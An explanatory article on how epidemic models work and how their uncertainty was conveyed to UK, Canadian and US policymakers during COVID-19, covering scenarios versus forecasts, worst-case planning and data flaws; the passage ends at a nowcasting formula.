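# Communicating Uncertainty from Epidemic Models to Policymakers

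## How epidemic models work and how their results reach governments

An epidemic model is a mathematical description of how an infection spreads through a population. Governments use these models to estimate how many hospital beds they will need in the coming weeks and to compare policies they have not yet tried. The results are uncertain for several reasons, and the ministers and officials who act on them are seldom the people who produced them. How to report that uncertainty became a pressing practical question during COVID-19. McCabe, Kont and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models*, judged that the graphs of the time often showed it poorly.

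Daniel Bernoulli built a probabilistic model of smallpox inoculation in the 18th century, and Ross, Kermack and McKendrick laid the foundations of the modern theory in the early 20th. Neil Ferguson, who led the COVID-19 modelling team at Imperial College London, gave this history to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). He added that all current models still include those early concepts.

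### The compartmental model

A compartmental model sorts the population into a few groups and keeps count of how many people are in each. In the version known as SEIR, the groups are the susceptible, who can catch the infection; the exposed, who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on; the infectious; and the recovered, who in the simplest version stay immune for good. Write S, E and I for the shares of the population in the first three groups. Then:

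$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \beta S I - \frac{E}{L} \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{E}{L} - \frac{I}{D}$$

Here β (beta) is the number of people one infectious person would infect in a day if everybody were still susceptible, L is the average number of days a person spends exposed, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The recovered fraction is 1 − S − E − I. People leave each group at the same rate as they enter the next. The rate of new infections depends on the product of S and I, because each infection requires one susceptible person and one infectious person. New infections therefore rise as the number of infectious people grows and fall once too few susceptible people remain, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

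β, L and D are parameters, the numbers a modeller feeds in. A computer takes the shares on the first day, applies the equations to get the next day's shares, and repeats. One simulated epidemic made in this way, from one set of inputs, is a run.

In the simplest version, everyone mixes equally with everyone else. This usually makes the predicted epidemic too large and its peak too high (Ogden, Acheson and colleagues, 2024, *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada*), so modellers add survey data on how often people of different ages meet. The models behind pandemic advice also divided people into many more groups. Imperial's team separated mild infections from those needing hospital care, and followed patients through general wards, intensive care and recovery. Other models simulate every individual, along with households, schools and workplaces. They are well suited to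 questions about contact tracing or home isolation but need far more computing.

### R, growth rate and doubling time

The basic reproduction number, R0, equals β times D and is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. This average falls as immunity builds up or people cut their contacts, and epidemiologists call its current value R. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. Blocking a share 1 − 1/R0 of transmission brings R down to 1. That share is half if R0 is 2 and three quarters if R0 is 4.

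R has no clock attached. For speed one needs the growth rate, r, which is the proportional increase in new infections per day, or the doubling time, which is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by r. Converting between R and r requires the time that passes between one infection and the next. For the SEIR model early in an epidemic, *The approximately universal shapes of epidemic curves in the Susceptible-Exposed-Infectious-Recovered (SEIR) model* gives the exact relation:

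$$R_0 = (1 + rL)(1 + rD)$$

Two diseases with the same R0 can leave a government very different amounts of time to respond. If the latent period L is 3 days, the infectious period D is 5 days and the growth rate r is 0.2 a day, then R0 is (1 + rL)(1 + rD) = 1.6 × 2 = 3.2, and infections double about every three and a half days. If both periods are twice as long and R0 is still 3.2, infections double about every seven days.

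The conversion also depends on an assumption about the gap between successive infections. Growth can be estimated fairly directly from surveillance data, but R has to be calculated with a formula, which depends on how the modeller describes that gap. With r at 0.2 and an average gap, T, of 8 days, as in the example, the SEIR formula gives 3.2. If every gap lasts exactly 8 days, the correct formula is R0 = e^(rT), which appears in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* and gives about 5. A model with no exposed group gives 1 + rT, or 2.6. The share of transmission a government would have to block therefore ranges from 62% to 80% on the same data. When people mix unequally, the conversion also depends on who meets whom, as *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* demonstrates.

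R also does not measure how many people are infected, and estimates of it lag behind transmission. People whose cases appear in today's records caught the virus a week or more ago, and the UK's committee took another three or four days to approve each estimate. Ferguson estimated that most of the weekly R values the government published described transmission two to three weeks earlier.

### From a fitted model to a 95% interval

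Modellers take some parameters from separate studies and estimate the rest by fitting the model to data. They try many combinations of values and look for those that best reproduce the recorded cases, hospital admissions or deaths. Many combinations usually fit about equally well, and each produces a different projection.

McCabe and colleagues fitted an SEIR model with age groups to COVID-19 deaths and intensive-care demand. They then sampled parameter sets that were plausible given the fit, and presented 100 runs for each of two policies. For each date, they ranked the 100 values to find the median, or middle value, and the 95% interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th centile.

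That interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value on that date if the equations describe the epidemic well enough, the modellers have understood the flaws in their data, and the assumed policy and behaviour come about. It does not account for the chance that one of these conditions fails. It also applies only to a single date. The shaded band on a graph joins many such intervals, so an epidemic can easily move outside the band at some point even when each daily interval is correct.

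Projections can miss when one of their conditions fails, as happened in the UK in the summer of 2021. In July, Imperial and SPI-M-O, the UK government's modelling committee, projected more than 100,000 cases a day within a week or two, and Ferguson called that figure "almost inevitable" on television. Cases peaked at a little over 60,000, fell for two weeks and then hovered around 25,000. Later analyses suggested that the European football championship had temporarily raised contacts between people, and that the many self-isolation notices sent by the contact-tracing app may have reduced them. Ferguson, who now calls the remark ill-advised, says the modelling groups still have no definitive explanation.

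### Where the uncertainty comes from

Lists of the sources of uncertainty differ slightly. In *Modelling for policy*, Behrend, Basáñez and colleagues (2020) name fitted parameters, data inputs, model structure and chance, and advise policymakers to reject any projection without uncertainty bounds. Ogden and colleagues name measurement error, variable parameters and structure. For policy work, the assumed scenario should be listed separately, because the policymaker reading the result may decide whether that scenario happens.

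| Source | What is unknown | Example from COVID-19 | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario assumptions | What governments, the public and the virus will do | Officials gave modellers an assumed speed of vaccine rollout | A decision by government; otherwise only the passage of time |
| Data | How closely the records match real infections | PCR tests confirmed only about a third of UK infections between June 2020 and January 2022 | Infection surveys that test people regardless of symptoms |
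| Parameters | The true values of the model's inputs | In early December 2021 Omicron's severity was unknown, so Imperial's team gave it the same severity as Delta | Clinical and household studies; more weeks of data |
| Chance | Which random events will occur | One early case may infect nobody, or a roomful of people | Nothing, for a given outbreak |
| Structure | Whether the equations omit something that matters | Early models had no waning of immunity; modellers added it as evidence arrived in late 2020 | Comparison with other models and with later events |

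Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if more knowledge could reduce it, and *aleatory* if it comes from randomness that no knowledge of the disease would remove. McCabe and colleagues separated the two by plotting ten runs of daily deaths in three ways. In one plot only the parameters varied between runs, in another only chance events did, and in the third both did, which made the runs spread much more widely. Knowing the parameters exactly would remove the extra spread and leave the part due to chance, which matters most while few people are infected. In a large epidemic, chance events roughly cancel out, so a model without randomness is a good approximation.

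Waiting helps a government only when the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that new data can supply; uncertainty from chance calls for spare capacity. In early 2021 nobody knew how well vaccines would block transmission or how people would behave as restrictions lifted. Modelling showed that the course of the epidemic depended heavily on both, and that only more data would settle them. According to *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of the UK's technical report on the pandemic (updated in 2023), this led to the recommendation that reopening should follow data rather than dates. The government planned four steps with at least five weeks between them. When the Delta variant arrived, it delayed the last step by four weeks, which gave it time to measure the variant and vaccinate more people. Ferguson's team later used a model to estimate that the delay cut the peak in hospital admissions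 about threefold.

### The British chain

In the UK, modelling results went from university groups to SPI-M-O (the operational arm of the Scientific Pandemic Infections Group on Modelling), then to SAGE (the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies), then to the government's chief advisers and other officials, and finally to ministers. Ferguson, perhaps the country's best-known modeller, had no meetings or discussions with UK ministers during the pandemic.

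To produce useful results, a modelling group needs a clear question from policymakers and some idea of which policies they would consider. During the UK's Covid-19 response, modellers often had neither. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) records evidence from John Edmunds, of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, that modellers were slow to examine lockdown in detail in early March 2020 because they did not know whether such measures were politically acceptable. Later, officials overwhelmed SPI-M-O with requests for too many narrowly specified scenarios.

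SPI-M-O needed comparable results from several groups. It also needed each group's assumptions, because these explained most of the differences between models, which were sometimes large. From about May 2020 it combined estimates from at least three models, and often more than ten, into a single range for R, giving each model equal weight. Members compared long-range scenarios and identified what they had in common, rather than averaging them. Agreement among independent models guards against coding errors and one team's biases, but seeking agreement can also leave a committee sounding less certain than the evidence warrants. In December 2020 SPI-M-O said that the cause of the Alpha variant's faster spread was unclear and might be a shorter gap between infections. Ferguson maintains that analysis by Imperial and Public Health England had already ruled out that explanation, though he does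 not think the caution delayed any decision.

At SAGE, virologists, clinicians and behavioural scientists had to be able to question modelling results they could not have produced themselves. Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that members challenged one another's evidence as any scientists would, and that she sometimes presented the modellers' consensus herself. SAGE needed to know the reasons for that consensus and its weak points, but it passed on less detail. Its minutes were written as a consensus statement that rated confidence only occasionally and left out dissenting views. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, told the inquiry that SAGE should have marked high and low confidence from the beginning.

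Advisers disagreed about whether the advice should have included dissenting views. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, argued that a single view gives policymakers too few options and steers them towards one. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, answered that a prime minister given several expert opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry supported consensus, which by one co-chair's estimate added two days at most, but wants future minutes to state the group's confidence and explain what causes the uncertainty. That would meet only part of Woolhouse's complaint, because a minister told that confidence is low would know the advice may be wrong but not what the minority thought instead.

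Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, tried to explain the range of opinion aloud when they briefed the Prime Minister, which helped those in the room and anyone who saw a note of the meeting. Officials who later passed the result on had to work from paper, so they needed its assumptions, date and main doubts in writing. Without these, readers can misinterpret a result. On 31 October 2020, as the government moved to a second lockdown, the BBC obtained a slide of supposed forecasts from four groups. They were winter planning scenarios more than two weeks old, made before England's regional tiers of restrictions existed, and Ferguson states that SAGE never considered them.

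Ministers need less detail than anyone else in the chain, but it has to bear on a choice they face. Ogden and colleagues point out that even a very uncertain model may still be good enough to show whether a wave will be big or small, or whether one measure is better than another or than nothing. Ministers also need a settled forum for hearing the results. SAGE at first reported to COBR, the government's emergency committee. From mid-March to May 2020 a set of ministerial groups took over, and Vallance found it unclear how scientific advice reached them. In its response to the inquiry, the UK Government (2026) points to revised crisis guidance that makes two Cabinet committees the default, one for strategy and one for operations.

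### A shorter chain in Canada

Britain was unusual in leaving so much of this work to universities. Denmark, the Netherlands and Australia brought modellers into government, and Canada has modellers on the staff of its national public health agency, who run their own models, including one that simulates individuals, and work with academics through a standing network. Ogden and colleagues, most of whom modelled for Canadian governments during the pandemic, recommend this arrangement because it lets modellers, managers and decision-makers build relationships before a crisis and agree at the outset on what is needed and what is possible. Their review draws on members' experience and does not test whether Canada conveys uncertainty to decision-makers better than Britain does. It does report that, as in Britain, some politicians, journalists and members of the public in Canada mistook early "what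 if" scenarios for forecasts and concluded that the modelling had been wrong when the worst of them did not happen.

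## Separating scenario assumptions from forecasts

Readers in Britain and Canada mistook "what if" scenarios for forecasts, which answer a different question. A forecast describes what the modeller expects to happen, usually over the next few weeks, allowing for what governments and the public will probably do. A projection describes what would happen under a given scenario, whether or not anyone expects that scenario to occur. A hospital manager deciding how many nurses to call in next week needs a forecast, but a minister deciding whether to close schools needs two projections, one with schools open and one with them closed. A forecast would be little use to the minister because the modeller would have to guess the minister's decision to produce it.

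The modeller and the policymaker therefore have to agree on the question before anyone runs a model. That question depends partly on how far ahead they want to look. According to SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020), infections that have already happened determine much of what happens in the next three weeks. By six weeks, recent policies have also had an effect, but its size is unknown at the start. The committee considered its models' numbers very uncertain beyond six weeks and thought these longer timescales were useful only for scenarios.

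The committee's regular six-week "medium-term projections" were between a forecast and a scenario. They extended current trends, assuming that policy and behaviour would not change. SPI-M-O's *Medium term projections explainer* (2020) estimates that a new restriction takes one to two weeks to affect hospital admissions and three to four weeks to affect deaths, so the projections were close to forecasts at first. By the sixth week, they were scenarios in which nobody had reacted to a growing epidemic.

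Modellers and policymakers both have reasons to blur the distinction between scenarios and forecasts. Metcalf, Edmunds and Lessler (2014), in *Six challenges in modelling for public health policy*, observed that modellers dislike producing several scenarios on poorly supported assumptions and would rather give one based on their best evidence. Policymakers often want a single number to act on. A number from a planning scenario then looks like a prediction, even when everyone involved in the discussion knows where it came from. People outside the discussion do not know this, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later found that ministers also confused scenarios with predictions.

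### Why an interval belongs to one scenario

Suppose a modeller reports 95% intervals for peak daily hospital admissions of 1,000 to 2,000 in a mild scenario and 4,000 to 6,000 in a severe one. Each interval applies only if its scenario occurs. Merging them into "1,000 to 6,000" would be misleading because the model does not provide a probability for that range. Readers would also naturally take the middle of it, about 3,500, as the most likely peak, even though a peak of that size is unlikely in either scenario.

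An overall interval requires a probability for each scenario. If the severe scenario has probability p and the mild one has the rest, the probability that the peak falls below any number x is

$$F(x) = (1-p)\,F_{\text{mild}}(x) + p\,F_{\text{severe}}(x)$$

where each F on the right is the same probability within one scenario. The overall 95% interval runs from the x at which F(x) reaches 2.5% to the x at which it reaches 97.5%. If the uncertainty within each scenario follows a normal, or bell-shaped, curve, the results are:

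| Probability of the severe scenario | Overall 95% interval for peak daily admissions |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 to 2,200 |
| 10% | 1,000 to 5,300 |
| 50% | 1,100 to 5,800 |

Two planners who agree about every run of the model can still have upper estimates that differ by more than 3,000 admissions a day if one gives the severe scenario a 2% probability and the other gives it 10%. The calculation also assumes that one of the two scenarios will happen, which is rarely true of an epidemic.

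### How modellers choose scenarios

A common design varies two factors, each at two levels, to produce four scenarios. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which has brought academic teams together since December 2020 to make projections months ahead, used this two-by-two design in all but its first round. Its organisers asked public health officials what they most needed to know, then chose either two sources of uncertainty or one source and one policy. For example, the four scenarios might combine a more or less transmissible variant with a decision to approve or refuse vaccines for children. If approval prevents many hospital admissions with either variant, officials can approve the vaccine without waiting to learn which variant they face.

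The two levels should bracket the real value. Everything outside the two chosen subjects still needs an assumption, which readers can easily overlook because it is the same in all four scenarios.

SPI-M-O sometimes used a simpler design when nobody could say how much a policy would change transmission. As *Chapter 5* describes, modellers assumed several values of R from a given date and projected the epidemic under each. Officials could see how large a rise in transmission hospitals could manage, and later check which curve the incoming data followed. This meant that modellers did not have to guess the effect of each step of the 2021 reopening in advance.

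Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M-O, supported his colleague John Edmunds's evidence that modellers did not know which policies were acceptable. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that in 2020 the government did not share its plans with the modellers or tell them what it would count as a successful, or "less worse", outcome. "We cannot make a policy-neutral model," he said. Modellers who do not know what a government might do, or when, have to make something up, because they cannot put "nothing" into the model, and even a scenario with no change in policy makes an assumption about policy.

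The Cabinet Office began sending people to SPI-M-O meetings in January 2021, according to openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'*. The modellers gathered from them that success would mean avoiding a major surge over the next six months. With that aim in mind, they advised basing the reopening on data rather than dates.

### The reasonable worst case

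A reasonable worst case is a severe but plausible scenario that a government uses to plan for beds, tests and staff. It is not a prediction, and despite its name it is not an upper limit. In July 2020 the Cabinet Office asked SPI-M-O for one to cover the coming winter, and officials set many of its assumptions themselves. They told the modellers to keep contacts outside the household at about 70% of normal until the end of July (SPI-M-O, *Update on reasonable worst case scenarios*, 2020). Ferguson recalls that they also fixed the path of new infections until the end of November. For the period after that, they asked the modellers to try three strengths of restriction. The severity of the scenario's autumn epidemic was therefore an assumption that officials had chosen.

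In that scenario, England had a steady 12,000 to 13,000 new infections a day from mid-September to the end of October. On a slide dated 20 September, McLean (2020) warned that without immediate action the real epidemic would pass the worst case within days, and then exceed what the health service and the contact-tracing system had planned for. Shortly afterwards, SPI-M-O combined five models and estimated 13,000 to 49,000 infections a day. The scenario also had just over 64,000 hospital deaths between September and March. The UK had about 85,000 deaths associated with COVID-19 in those months, partly because the unforeseen Alpha variant was more transmissible and more severe.

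The label can also lead officials to discount a number that is the best estimate. In early March 2020, the planning assumption that 1% of infected people would die was labelled a "reasonable worst case". SAGE's minutes of 3 March recorded that the true share was likely to be lower. Ferguson disagreed and thought 1% a likely value, and later studies of the first wave estimated about the same figure. He felt that officials were treating the projections as unlikely, and on 10 March he asked those from the Prime Minister's office whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like.

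Planning for a severe epidemic can lead people to expect one. Before 2009, many modellers studied an extremely dangerous influenza pandemic, and governments stockpiled antiviral drugs. The pandemic that arrived was mild, and critics accused governments and modellers of wasting money and causing panic. Metcalf and colleagues defend the plans as possibly the best available for a rare catastrophe, but concede that the planning left many people believing every influenza pandemic would be catastrophic. A reasonable worst case is easier to interpret if the government publishes it next to a central scenario and explains which of its numbers are pessimistic.

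### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

If modellers do not attach probabilities to their scenarios, readers will supply their own, often by treating the worst scenario as the expected one or assuming that all are equally likely. Planners also need probabilities to weigh costs. Paying for 3,000 extra beds may be sensible if the severe scenario has a 30% chance and wasteful if it has a 2% chance, and modellers probably know better than planners which figure is closer to the truth.

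A probability makes little sense for a scenario that describes the policymaker's own choice. Modellers who tell a minister that there is a 40% chance of a lockdown are only predicting what the minister will decide. There may also be so little evidence about public behaviour or a new variant that the probability is a guess. Once modellers use that guess to calculate an overall interval, readers can no longer separate its effect from that of the data. Four scenarios also never cover every possibility, so their probabilities are too high if they add up to 100%.

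These objections apply more to some parts of a scenario than to others. In a two-by-two design that crosses a policy with a property of the virus, modellers can give rough probabilities to the two levels of the property, reserving some probability for neither being right, and give none to the policy. They can revise these probabilities as evidence arrives and still report the interval for each scenario separately, so that readers who disagree with the probabilities can still use the intervals.

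### How the American scenarios turned out

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) tested how often scenarios come near reality. The hub produced 16 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022 and published 14 of them. Each round had four scenarios, and four to nine teams made projections for each one, 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

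A projection can be wrong because its scenario did not happen or because the model was wrong about what would follow from that scenario, so the evaluation assessed these two sources of error separately. The 14 published rounds had 28 pairs of assumptions, 19 of which could be checked against data. In 14 of those 19, the actual value fell between the two assumed levels. The organisers' assumptions were good for the properties of known variants but less good for vaccination. In the rounds that specified uptake month by month, actual uptake lay between the two assumed levels in only 55% of the weeks.

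New variants were a bigger problem. In 7 of the 14 published rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not included became dominant before the projection period ended, on average 22 weeks into it. The organisers needed about five weeks to turn agreed scenarios into published projections, which used up part of those 22 weeks. They withheld another round because Omicron had made it obsolete. Assigning the four scenarios probabilities that added up to 100% would have given no probability to what happened in half of the published rounds.

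To judge the models, Howerton and colleagues kept only the weeks before an unforeseen variant took over, and within those weeks only the one or two scenarios closest to events. They then measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the actual outcome. For the hub's ensemble, which combined the results of all the teams, the 95% intervals had coverage of 79% for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. A 95% interval should miss one time in twenty, but these missed about one time in five, even though the evaluators had chosen the closest scenarios with hindsight, so the abstract's phrase "near target levels" is generous. The ensemble still did far better than the typical single model, which had coverage of only about 40%.

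In the summer of 2021, the range of transmissibility assumed for the Delta variant in the scenarios included the actual value, yet the ensemble missed both the timing and the size of the Delta wave. Vaccine protection waned faster than expected and people changed their behaviour, but the scenarios did not vary either factor. The ensemble correctly identified whether cases, admissions or deaths would rise, stay level or fall in 43% of weeks, compared with 33% for random guessing, and it predicted only about a quarter of the increases.

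Scenarios are best suited to comparing policies, but the evaluation did not measure how accurate those comparisons were. That would be hard to do, because only one of the policies ever happens. Two rounds in 2022 helped officials decide to recommend updated booster vaccines for a wide range of ages, and for that decision the difference between the scenarios mattered more than the accuracy of either one.

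### Report 9, March 2020

Imperial College published the best-known projection of the pandemic on 16 March 2020. Usually known as Report 9, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) simulated every individual in Great Britain and the United States. It set R0 at 2.4 and tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. It assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital care, that 30% of those patients would need critical care, and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

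If governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus. About 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, before counting any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. The team also modelled "mitigation", which slows the epidemic without reversing it. The most effective version combined home isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine of their households and distancing by the over-70s. In the model, it halved deaths and cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds, but demand was still eight times what hospitals could provide, even after adding emergency beds. The team concluded that the only viable strategy was "suppression", which meant bringing R below 1.

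The Imperial team projected 510,000 deaths for a scenario that they called unlikely in the sentence introducing it. But they also wrote "we would predict" before the figure, so anyone quoting it without the scenario could truthfully say that Imperial had predicted half a million deaths.

Ferguson believes that those at a senior ministerial meeting on 15 March saw his team's slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and he says the government had in effect chosen suppression before Report 9 appeared. SAGE advised faster and more intensive measures on 16 March, and lockdown followed a week later. Report 9 did not model a lockdown like the one later imposed. Its strictest package closed schools and universities and cut social contacts outside home and work by 75%, but it cut workplace contacts by only 25%.

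Some critics called the do-nothing scenario alarmist. Ferguson answers that a modeller cannot calculate the benefit of a policy without a scenario that leaves it out. He also thinks the scenario's figure of 510,000 deaths was probably too low, because an overwhelmed health service would have saved fewer patients. Comparing that figure with the actual death toll is a poor test of the model, because the UK did intervene. The suppression scenarios are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. They underestimated deaths in the first wave, because the UK acted later than in any of them, and overestimated the peak number of patients in intensive care, partly because patients stayed there for less than the ten days the team had assumed.

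The conclusion about mitigation was much more robust than the individual numbers. Hospital demand in the model is proportional to the share of infected people who need a bed. If that share had been a third of what the team assumed, the best mitigation policy would still have required more than twice the available critical care. Ferguson concedes that the team could have explained this in the report, which would have shown ministers that the choice between the two strategies did not depend on whether the 510,000 figure was right.

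### The "4,000 deaths a day" slide, October 2020

The winter scenarios that the BBC obtained on 31 October 2020 described a "reasonably bad" winter and were a first step towards a new reasonable worst case. Four groups produced them between 9 and 19 October: Cambridge working with Public Health England, Imperial, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and Warwick. The groups assumed that R started between 1.3 and 1.5 and that transmission rose by about 10% over the winter months. They included no restrictions beyond those of early October, so they left out the regional tiers that began on the 14th.

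The four models produced widely different death tolls for England. The highest curve, which Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?* attributes to the Cambridge group, reached about 4,000 deaths a day. Taking the four models together, SPI-M-O concluded more modestly that the epidemic would be large, at around 2,000 deaths a day, and would peak in December.

On 31 October Vallance showed all four curves at the press conference announcing England's second lockdown. The slide's title included the condition "if no changes in policy or behaviour", and a line in capital letters described the curves as scenarios, not predictions or forecasts. He spent more time on the six-week projections, but many news outlets focused on the highest of the four curves.

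Critics pointed out that the curve was three weeks old and already looked wrong. Tom Goodenough wrote in *The Spectator* that it implied about 1,000 deaths a day by then, while the latest daily figure, from a Monday, was 136. Monday figures tended to be low because of weekend reporting delays, but those delays could not explain a sevenfold difference. Vallance told MPs on 3 November that the slide was meant to give the public a "scenario" of what could happen if nothing were done, not to scare people (ITV News, 2020).

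His answer was fair for December, because the lockdown removed the condition on which the peak depended. It did not explain why the curve was too high in early November, because the tiers were less than three weeks old and SPI-M-O estimated that a policy takes three to four weeks to affect deaths. Officials can check the start of a long-range scenario as they would a forecast, and they could have removed or redrawn this curve before showing it on television.

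When a government cites a model in public, it should publish the results, methods and main assumptions at the same time, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*. The regulator objected that the government had not done this for its 31 October press conference. In his reply, *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, Vallance (2020) agreed that timely publication was very important. The six-week projections from that press conference also contained errors. The Jersey Evening Post reported that officials had lowered the upper ends of the projections, which had been nearly 9,000 hospital admissions and 1,400 deaths a day by early December.

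Ferguson supported the lockdown but thinks the decision should have rested on the six-week projections alone. Those projections showed that hospital admissions would pass their April level by mid-November unless the government tightened national restrictions. He said at the time, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, that admissions were doubling every 17 days even with the tiers in place. The 4,000 figure was therefore unnecessary to the argument for lockdown, and opponents could easily attack it.

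### Omicron, December 2021

The most important assumption about the Omicron variant, that it was as severe as Delta, soon became outdated. Scientists identified Omicron as a variant of concern on 26 November 2021, when it was driving a new wave in South Africa. By 1 December Imperial's team was sharing preliminary estimates of how fast it spread and how well it evaded vaccines, but nobody in Britain could yet measure its severity.

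Early reports from South Africa suggested a milder disease. Britain differed in age structure, history of infection and vaccines, and *Chapter 5* maintains that it was impossible to tell whether the same would hold there. The first quantitative comparison, from South Africa, appeared on 21 December. Imperial published its own on 23 December, estimating that the risk of hospitalisation was about 40% lower than Delta's. With much more data in early 2022, Ferguson and other researchers estimated that the risk of hospital admission was 59% lower and the risk of death 69% lower.

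Suppose a model projects infections correctly and, assuming Delta's severity, projects 5,000 admissions a day. Using the 23 December severity estimate reduces that to 3,000, and using the later one reduces it to about 2,050. Similarly, 1,000 deaths a day become about 310. An interval calculated with Delta's severity would not account for this difference, however carefully the modellers had allowed for other sources of uncertainty.

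Assuming that Omicron was as severe as Delta was a defensible precaution, but a single value doesn't show ministers how much the results depend on it. In its Omicron rounds, the American hub varied two assumptions, one of which was severity, and modelled two levels of severity. Later estimates fell between those levels, and the rounds were among the hub's most accurate. The organisers had preliminary South African data and conditions were unusually stable, so the accuracy was not due to the design alone. But the design let officials compare results for a milder and a more severe virus before anyone knew which they faced. In December 2021, that comparison could have helped ministers judge whether to act at once or wait a week or two for a severity estimate.

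### Projections that change behaviour

When a projected disaster does not happen, modellers can say that the projection helped to prevent it. A minister who sees a projection of hospitals filling up under "no change in policy" may change the policy, and people who hear about the projection may stay at home. Either response makes the scenario's assumptions false. Whitty made a similar point in November 2020 when he told MPs that the projection of 4,000 deaths a day was "not intended to happen".

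Modellers could in principle include these reactions, but Ferguson says very few try, because nobody understands them well enough to quantify them. His Imperial colleague Steven Riley tried in March 2020, assuming that people would voluntarily cut their contacts once hospitals were overwhelmed and that this would stretch the epidemic to as long as 18 months. The model still gave between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths, partly because Riley also assumed that infection would become four to five times as deadly when hospitals could not cope.

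Ferguson thought at the time that history did not support such a long epidemic, and he now cites Bulgaria as evidence. Bulgaria had lifted most of its restrictions by the autumn of 2020 and lost 0.25% of its population in an explosive wave that November and December. Voluntary caution did reduce transmission in many countries, but a government could not count on it to come early or be strong enough.

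The modellers' reply is logically sound, but they could use it to excuse any projection that turned out too high. Timing can partly show whether it applies, since a change in behaviour cannot explain a gap between projected and actual deaths that opened before the change could have affected deaths. A fuller test is to rerun the same model with the policies, behaviour and variants that actually occurred. Howerton and colleagues suggest that this may be a better way to judge models than choosing the nearest scenario afterwards. If the rerun matches events, the original projection missed because its scenario did not happen. If the rerun still misses, the public's reaction to the projection does not fully explain the error.

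## Accounting for incomplete and delayed data

Modellers use records of real events both to fit their models and to test them, and the test is fair only if the records are accurate. In *Accounting for Uncertainty During a Pandemic*, Zelner, Riou and colleagues (2020) complained that COVID-19 studies commonly took case and death counts as given, although both were suspect.

### How the records go wrong

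An infection enters the case count only if the infected person seeks a test, tests positive, and has the result passed on to the authorities. If the same share of infections goes missing every week, modellers underestimate the size of the epidemic but can still get its growth rate right. If the share changes, they get both wrong, because the two growth rates add up:

$$r_{\text{reported cases}} = r_{\text{infections}} + r_{\text{share detected}}$$

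If infections double every 10 days while the share detected doubles over 20 days as new laboratories open, reported cases will double in less than seven days, and a model fitted to them will overestimate R. A shortage of tests has the opposite effect and can make a growing epidemic look stable. Zelner and colleagues point out that some early studies of Wuhan calculated growth directly from reported cases, which implicitly assumes that the share detected stayed constant.

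Other faults in the data last only days. *Reservoir* (2026), a large collection of simulated epidemics for training and testing models, adds several faults to its case counts, including low weekend figures, bad batches of laboratory tests, and reporting delays that shorten as the outbreak goes on.

Deaths are harder to miss than mild infections, but officials have to decide which ones to count. During COVID-19, Michigan started including people with suspected infections, while Colorado removed people who had the virus when they died but whose deaths were attributed to another cause. Either change alters the death curve even if the epidemic itself hasn't changed. The Wire Science's *Explained*, a 2021 version of the article by Zelner and colleagues, adds that political and economic calculations appear to have affected how accurately New York State reported deaths in nursing homes. Deaths may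 also be reported well after they occur, so a graph by date of report can show a peak on the day a registry office clears its backlog, even if the number of people who died that day was not unusual.

A list of individual patients with dates and outcomes would solve some of these problems. The list kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during COVID-19 left out several large regions, often did not record whether a patient had died, and came out only once a month, according to *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026). Researchers who needed current estimates therefore mostly used total counts.

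Random surveys avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to get tested, but the test itself can be wrong. Suppose 15 people out of 1,000 test positive for antibodies. If the test wrongly flags 5 uninfected people in every 1,000, about 10 of the 15 were really infected. If it wrongly flags 15 in every 1,000, perhaps none were. Zelner and colleagues cite a disputed antibody study from Stanford University whose result depended on the assumed accuracy of its test.

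| Measure | What it misses | Usual delay after infection | What can distort the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | People who never take a test | A week or more | Changes in the supply of tests or in who takes them |
| Hospital admissions | Infections too mild for hospital | One to two weeks | Changes in whom hospitals admit, or in the age of those infected |
| Deaths | People who die untested or outside the health system | Three to four weeks | New definitions; slow registration |
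| Random surveys | People who refuse, or who live in places the survey leaves out | Days to weeks, depending on the test and the survey | Small samples; false positives when infection is rare |
| Wastewater | Homes without a sewer connection | Several days | Rain; changes in how much virus each infected person sheds |

Comparing measures helps because they rarely fail in the same way at once. If reported cases fall while hospital admissions and virus levels in sewage rise, people are probably taking fewer tests. But the comparison requires several working surveillance systems, and Ogden and colleagues describe the supply of reliable data in Canada as a largely unresolved problem even after the pandemic.

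### Nowcasting

Nowcasting is the estimation of events that have already happened but have not yet reached the records. It requires old versions of the data as well as the latest one. Modellers look up how many admissions for a given date the records contained one day later, two days later and so on, and compare these counts with the final figure. Once they know what share normally arrives within *d* days, F(d), they divide the number reported so far, n, by that share:

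$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{n}{F(d)}$$

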